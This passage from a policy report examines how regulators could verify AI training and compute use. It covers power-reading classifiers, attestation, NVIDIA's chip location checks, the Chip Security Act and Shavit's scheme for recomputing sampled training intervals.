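Of the roughly 219 flagged jobs, 19 are prohibited, or about 9%. If a thorough investigation costs $50,000, investigating them all would cost about $11 million, or some $580,000 for each prohibited run. Cutting off every flagged customer would punish about ten innocent customers for each guilty one.

A second check could solve much of this problem. If it has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently, 18 prohibited jobs and four permitted ones will remain flagged. More than 80% of the customers still flagged would then have run prohibited jobs, although the checks would have missed two of the 20 prohibited jobs.

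The difficult part is making the second check independent of the first. If a bank's fraud model looked like a prohibited training run in one set of power readings, it would probably look the same in another. The second check therefore needs a different kind of evidence, such as the customer's explanation compared with its bills, or a sample of the work to recompute. It also has to be tolerable to 200 innocent customers, which rules out copying all their data.

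The real figures could be worse. At Rahman and Tajdari's error rates, the first test would raise about 305 false alarms even if none of the permitted jobs involved training. Their classifier looks for training of any kind, so if 3,000 of the permitted jobs were ordinary training, it would correctly flag nearly all of them, making the 20 prohibited jobs hard to find. A regulator would first have to set aside jobs that were too small to matter or that developers had already declared.

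Repeated readings would help somewhat. The 98.2% accuracy is for 30-second stretches, and a month-long job contains more than 86,000 of them. Averaging many stretches reduces the effect of random errors, but it doesn't help if the classifier consistently misclassifies a certain weather model as AI training.

### From software logs to signed statements

A training program normally logs each step, recording the time, the number of tokens processed and how well the model is predicting. A complete log would let a regulator add up the operations directly. But it would also expose the developer's methods, and a dishonest developer could edit it because they control the program that writes it. Logs are most useful when compared with someone else's records. If the log covers 40 days of training but Birch billed for 100 days of constant work, the developer has to explain the other 60 days.

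Trusted execution makes this kind of evidence harder to fake. It works as follows:

1. The hardware runs a program in a sealed environment and encrypts its memory, so that even the company operating the server can't read the data.
2. Before the program starts, the hardware calculates a fingerprint of it, a short number that changes if anybody alters the software.
3. The hardware signs the fingerprint with a secret key that the manufacturer put there.
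4. An outsider checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of software it has already examined.

An attestation is a signed statement that lets a customer prove to an outsider which program is running without handing over the data. The outsider still has to trust both the manufacturer and the program.

NVIDIA already sells chips that can do part of this. Its free monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, collects measurements of each chip's configuration, signed by the chip. An NVIDIA server compares them with values the company recorded when it built the chip's firmware (the basic software that controls the hardware) and returns a pass or a fail. The service repeats the check daily or on demand. A pass shows that the chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its firmware, but it doesn't show what the customer's program is doing.

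Fleet Intelligence supports attestation only on the Blackwell generation and its successor, Vera Rubin. On the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, it can collect readings but not signed proof. So it can't attest Birch's H100s or the H200s that the United States allows into China case by case.

An attestation about training would need trusted software or circuits that count operations and sign only the total. Ansari describes a proposed design that spreads 10,000 small security blocks across a chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would use at most 0.5% of an H100's transistors. Each block would hold an allowance of computing that shrinks with use, and the chip would stop working without a new license. Another design puts the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a separate processor that inspects everything going in or out.

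The H100 already has counters for operations, memory access and network traffic, but its designers built them for debugging, and people who control the firmware can reach them. Ansari would use those counters first, where providers cooperate, and develop the enclosed processor for cases that need stronger proof. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure mechanisms and another four years to get them into wide use. On that estimate, even a project that started now would not cover most chips before mid-2032.

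### Where a chip is

A chip that can sign messages can also provide evidence of its location, because no signal travels faster than light. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server checks the signature and measures the delay. Light covers about 200 kilometers of optical fiber in a millisecond, so each millisecond of the round trip allows for a distance of at most about 100 kilometers between the server and the chip.

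A fast reply is good evidence that a chip is nearby, but a slow one proves very little. If a server in Kuala Lumpur queries a chip and gets an answer after six milliseconds, the chip must be within 600 kilometers, which rules out mainland China. If the answer takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be in Shanghai or across the street on a slow connection. The method also depends on the secret key staying inside the chip.

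Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the tool is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not always Singapore from Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city across the strait.

NVIDIA's monitoring software was optional when the company first described it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*. On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA said it would make Fleet Intelligence mandatory for neoclouds outside the United States. The tool estimates location from communication delays and server readings, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*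 (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security uses the tool's records in audits and that NVIDIA will also keep checking customers' sites after shipment.

The tool covers more than 100,000 chips so far, fewer than the 136,000 that Megaspeed alone imported, and NVIDIA hasn't given a date for the new requirement. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. A smuggler has a strong reason to disconnect a chip from the service, so the main warning sign would be a chip that stops reporting. Chips also stop reporting when they break, are unplugged or are in storage, so someone has to check in person to find out why.

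Location checks are even less effective against renting. If Birch keeps its chips in Portugal, the chips will pass every check even if Dogwood's engineers use them from Beijing.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require location checks. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require a security mechanism for exported advanced AI chips. Under the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, the department would have to require, within a year of enactment, mechanisms that allow "reliable verification" of whether a chip has been illegally diverted (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*).

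The bill leaves the choice of mechanism to the department. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three possibilities:

- inspections of the facility,
- signed statements by the company, or
- signals from the chip that show where it is.

These would give very different levels of assurance. A company's statement about its own chips gives little assurance if the company itself is smuggling them. The bill calls for "periodic" inspections, but Rehman argues that they should be random or at very short notice, as in nuclear inspections, because a company that knows when inspectors are coming can move the evidence first. Rehman also considers the deadlines far too long, but they are upper limits, so the department could act sooner.

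The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could implement them. The industry's objection is much less convincing now that NVIDIA has decided to require location checks from its own customers, at least for finding the rough location of recent chips.

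On December 3, Senate Banking Committee Chair Tim Scott backed adding a group of chip bills to the annual defense bill. Politico called this "a significant endorsement" (quoted in Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). According to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed, and Congress has passed the defense bill every year for more than half a century. The Chip Security Act therefore has a good chance of becoming law, but had not done so by December 5.

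The act deals with smuggled chips. Another bill in the group, the AI Overwatch Act, addresses remote access to chips in overseas data centers.

### Recomputing part of a training run

None of the methods so far can prove that a developer trained a particular model in the way it claims. Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a scheme that could:

1. Firmware on each AI chip occasionally records a fingerprint of the weights in the chip's memory.
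2. The developer keeps a full record of each training run, including the program, its settings, the data in the order the model saw it, and saved copies of the model at regular intervals.
3. An inspector picks chips at random and reads the fingerprints stored on them.
4. The developer shows which training run produced each fingerprint.
5. The inspector picks parts of that run at random, starts from one saved copy, repeats the training with the recorded data, and compares the result with the next saved copy.
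6. If they match closely enough, the inspector checks whether the run obeyed the rules, for example on its total size.

The scheme also requires officials to track the supply of chips, since an inspector can't sample a chip that nobody has declared.

Checking a random sample of chips makes inspection practical. If a run uses 14,000 of a country's 100,000 declared chips, a sample of 30 has a 99% chance of including at least one that took part. If a run uses 1,000 chips out of a million, inspectors would need to examine about 3,000 for a 95% chance. Both figures assume that every chip used in the run recorded a fingerprint during it.

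An inspector can check a training run by recomputing random parts of it. Suppose a developer saves 1,000 copies of the model's weights during a run and falsifies 5% of the intervals between them. An inspector who repeats 60 random intervals has about a 95% chance of finding a false one. Repeating that many intervals for the 400-billion-parameter model that 14,000 H100s trained in 100 days would take the same chips about six days. The saved weights would fill 800 terabytes at 16 bits. A developer that falsified only one interval would have a 94% chance of escaping detection, although that interval would hide only a thousandth of the training.

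An inspector cannot expect results to match exactly. When thousands of chips add up numbers in a slightly different order, the rounding errors differ, and these differences can grow from step to step. The inspector therefore has to accept small deviations, but allowing larger ones leaves more room for cheating.

The inspector also needs the developer's most valuable secrets to repeat the training. Shavit proposes doing this on machines that both sides trust, so that the inspector learns the result without keeping the data or the model. Trusted execution could serve the same purpose. However, building a cluster that rival companies or governments both trust is hard, and nobody has yet used the whole scheme to enforce a rule on a frontier model.

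The scheme is designed for training. The weights don't change during inference, so there is no sequence of saved copies to check. An inspector could repeat a sample of recorded requests and confirm that a declared model produced the answers, but still wouldn't know why the customer wanted them.

### What a neutral broker could certify

Suppose a regulator asks Birch for a certificate about Dogwood's rental. Birch wants to stay neutral and won't read Dogwood's code or data.

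| Statement | Could Birch certify it? |
|---|---|
| Dogwood rented 1,000 H100s for 30 days | Yes, from its bills |
| This rental alone didn't reach 10^25 FLOP | Yes, by arithmetic |
| The chips stayed in Portugal | Yes, since Birch runs them and can inspect them |
| The work looked like training | Yes, with a known rate of error on ordinary work |
| The work wasn't part of a larger run at other providers | No |
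| Dogwood trained on the data it declared | Only if Dogwood agreed to attestation or recomputation |
| An inference job had a harmless purpose | No |

Most of these statements would already be useful. If Dogwood told Birch that it wanted to run a finished chatbot, but weeks of readings looked like training, Birch could report the contradiction without knowing anything else about the program. Birch should call this a sign of training, not proof, and let officials ask Dogwood to explain.

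None of these methods can establish the purpose of an inference job. A hospital's security team and a criminal gang could run the same model on the same medical software to look for weaknesses, and the bill, power readings and attestation would be the same for both. Even the text of their requests might be the same, because the difference is whether they afterwards repair the weaknesses or exploit them.

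The US remote-access rule's exemption for recommender systems raises an easier version of this problem. A provider has to tell one kind of inference from another, but it doesn't need to know the customer's motives. The experiments by Rahman and Tajdari and by Gargiulo and Kulp didn't try to distinguish kinds of inference. WAVE distinguished families of inference work with 87% to 93% accuracy, but it would make a retailer's website recommendations at least 13 times slower, which few retailers would accept.

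### Privacy, tampering, cost and distrust

Physical readings don't always protect privacy, though supporters of monitoring often say they do because the readings contain no code or data. Rahman and Tajdari make this argument for their nine readings, and it is reasonable for measurements taken once a second. But Gargiulo and Kulp cite other researchers who used signals leaking from hardware to recover the design and weights of AI models, so an auditor's sensor could also be used for spying.

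Collecting less detail would reduce this danger. Gargiulo and Kulp took 10 million measurements a second, but their classifier worked nearly as well with one in every 256. A monitor could also analyze the readings on site and send out only the result. Neither step would satisfy customers who object to any monitoring of their work. Sastry and colleagues included privacy-preserving workload monitoring among their policy options but noted that they disagreed widely among themselves about which options, if any, were desirable.

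NVIDIA's new requirement makes the issue more pressing because Fleet Intelligence collects power, temperature and utilization readings much like those Rahman and Tajdari used to detect training. NVIDIA promotes it for maintenance, integrity checks and, more recently, export compliance. If NVIDIA or the US government later wanted to know which foreign customers were training models, NVIDIA would already be receiving much of the necessary data. NVIDIA has published the code of the program that collects the readings, so customers can at least check what it sends.

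The reliability of any monitor depends on who controls it. Dogwood rents servers and can't easily change what Birch's systems record, but Birch runs the servers and could send a regulator invented readings. To prevent this, Rahman and Tajdari would require hardware that protects the readings at the source, signs them on the way to the regulator, and proves that nobody has replaced the monitoring software. These protections are still mostly at the design stage. An auditor's own sensor avoids some of the problem, but the auditor needs access to the site, and Gargiulo and Kulp expect that a regulator would probably need to monitor the site continuously. Ansari argues that the standard should be hardware that reveals tampering, as in nuclear inspections, because no hardware can resist every attack by a government.

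Cost is a smaller obstacle for big sites. Assuming a sensor and recorder cost $500 per chip, equipping 14,000 H100s would cost $7 million, about 3% of the chips' annual revenue at $2 per chip-hour. Because chips in one training run do similar work, an auditor could monitor a random sample for much less. Staff and security would probably cost more than the equipment.

Distrust between governments is the hardest obstacle. A Chinese inspector who relied on NVIDIA's attestations would have to trust an American company's secret keys, and an American inspector would have the same problem with a Chinese chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends six largely independent layers of verification, so that no government has to rely on any single layer. One layer uses security features inside the chips, and two use separate devices attached to the chips,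 which both sides could examine. The researchers warn that some of this technology doesn't exist yet or hasn't faced serious attempts to break it, and that the system would need safeguards against abuse of power.

The other three layers rely on people, for example through programs that protect whistleblowers. These layers are slower and less predictable than sensors, and a government can intimidate its own engineers. But an engineer may know what an inference job is for, which can't be determined from chip readings.
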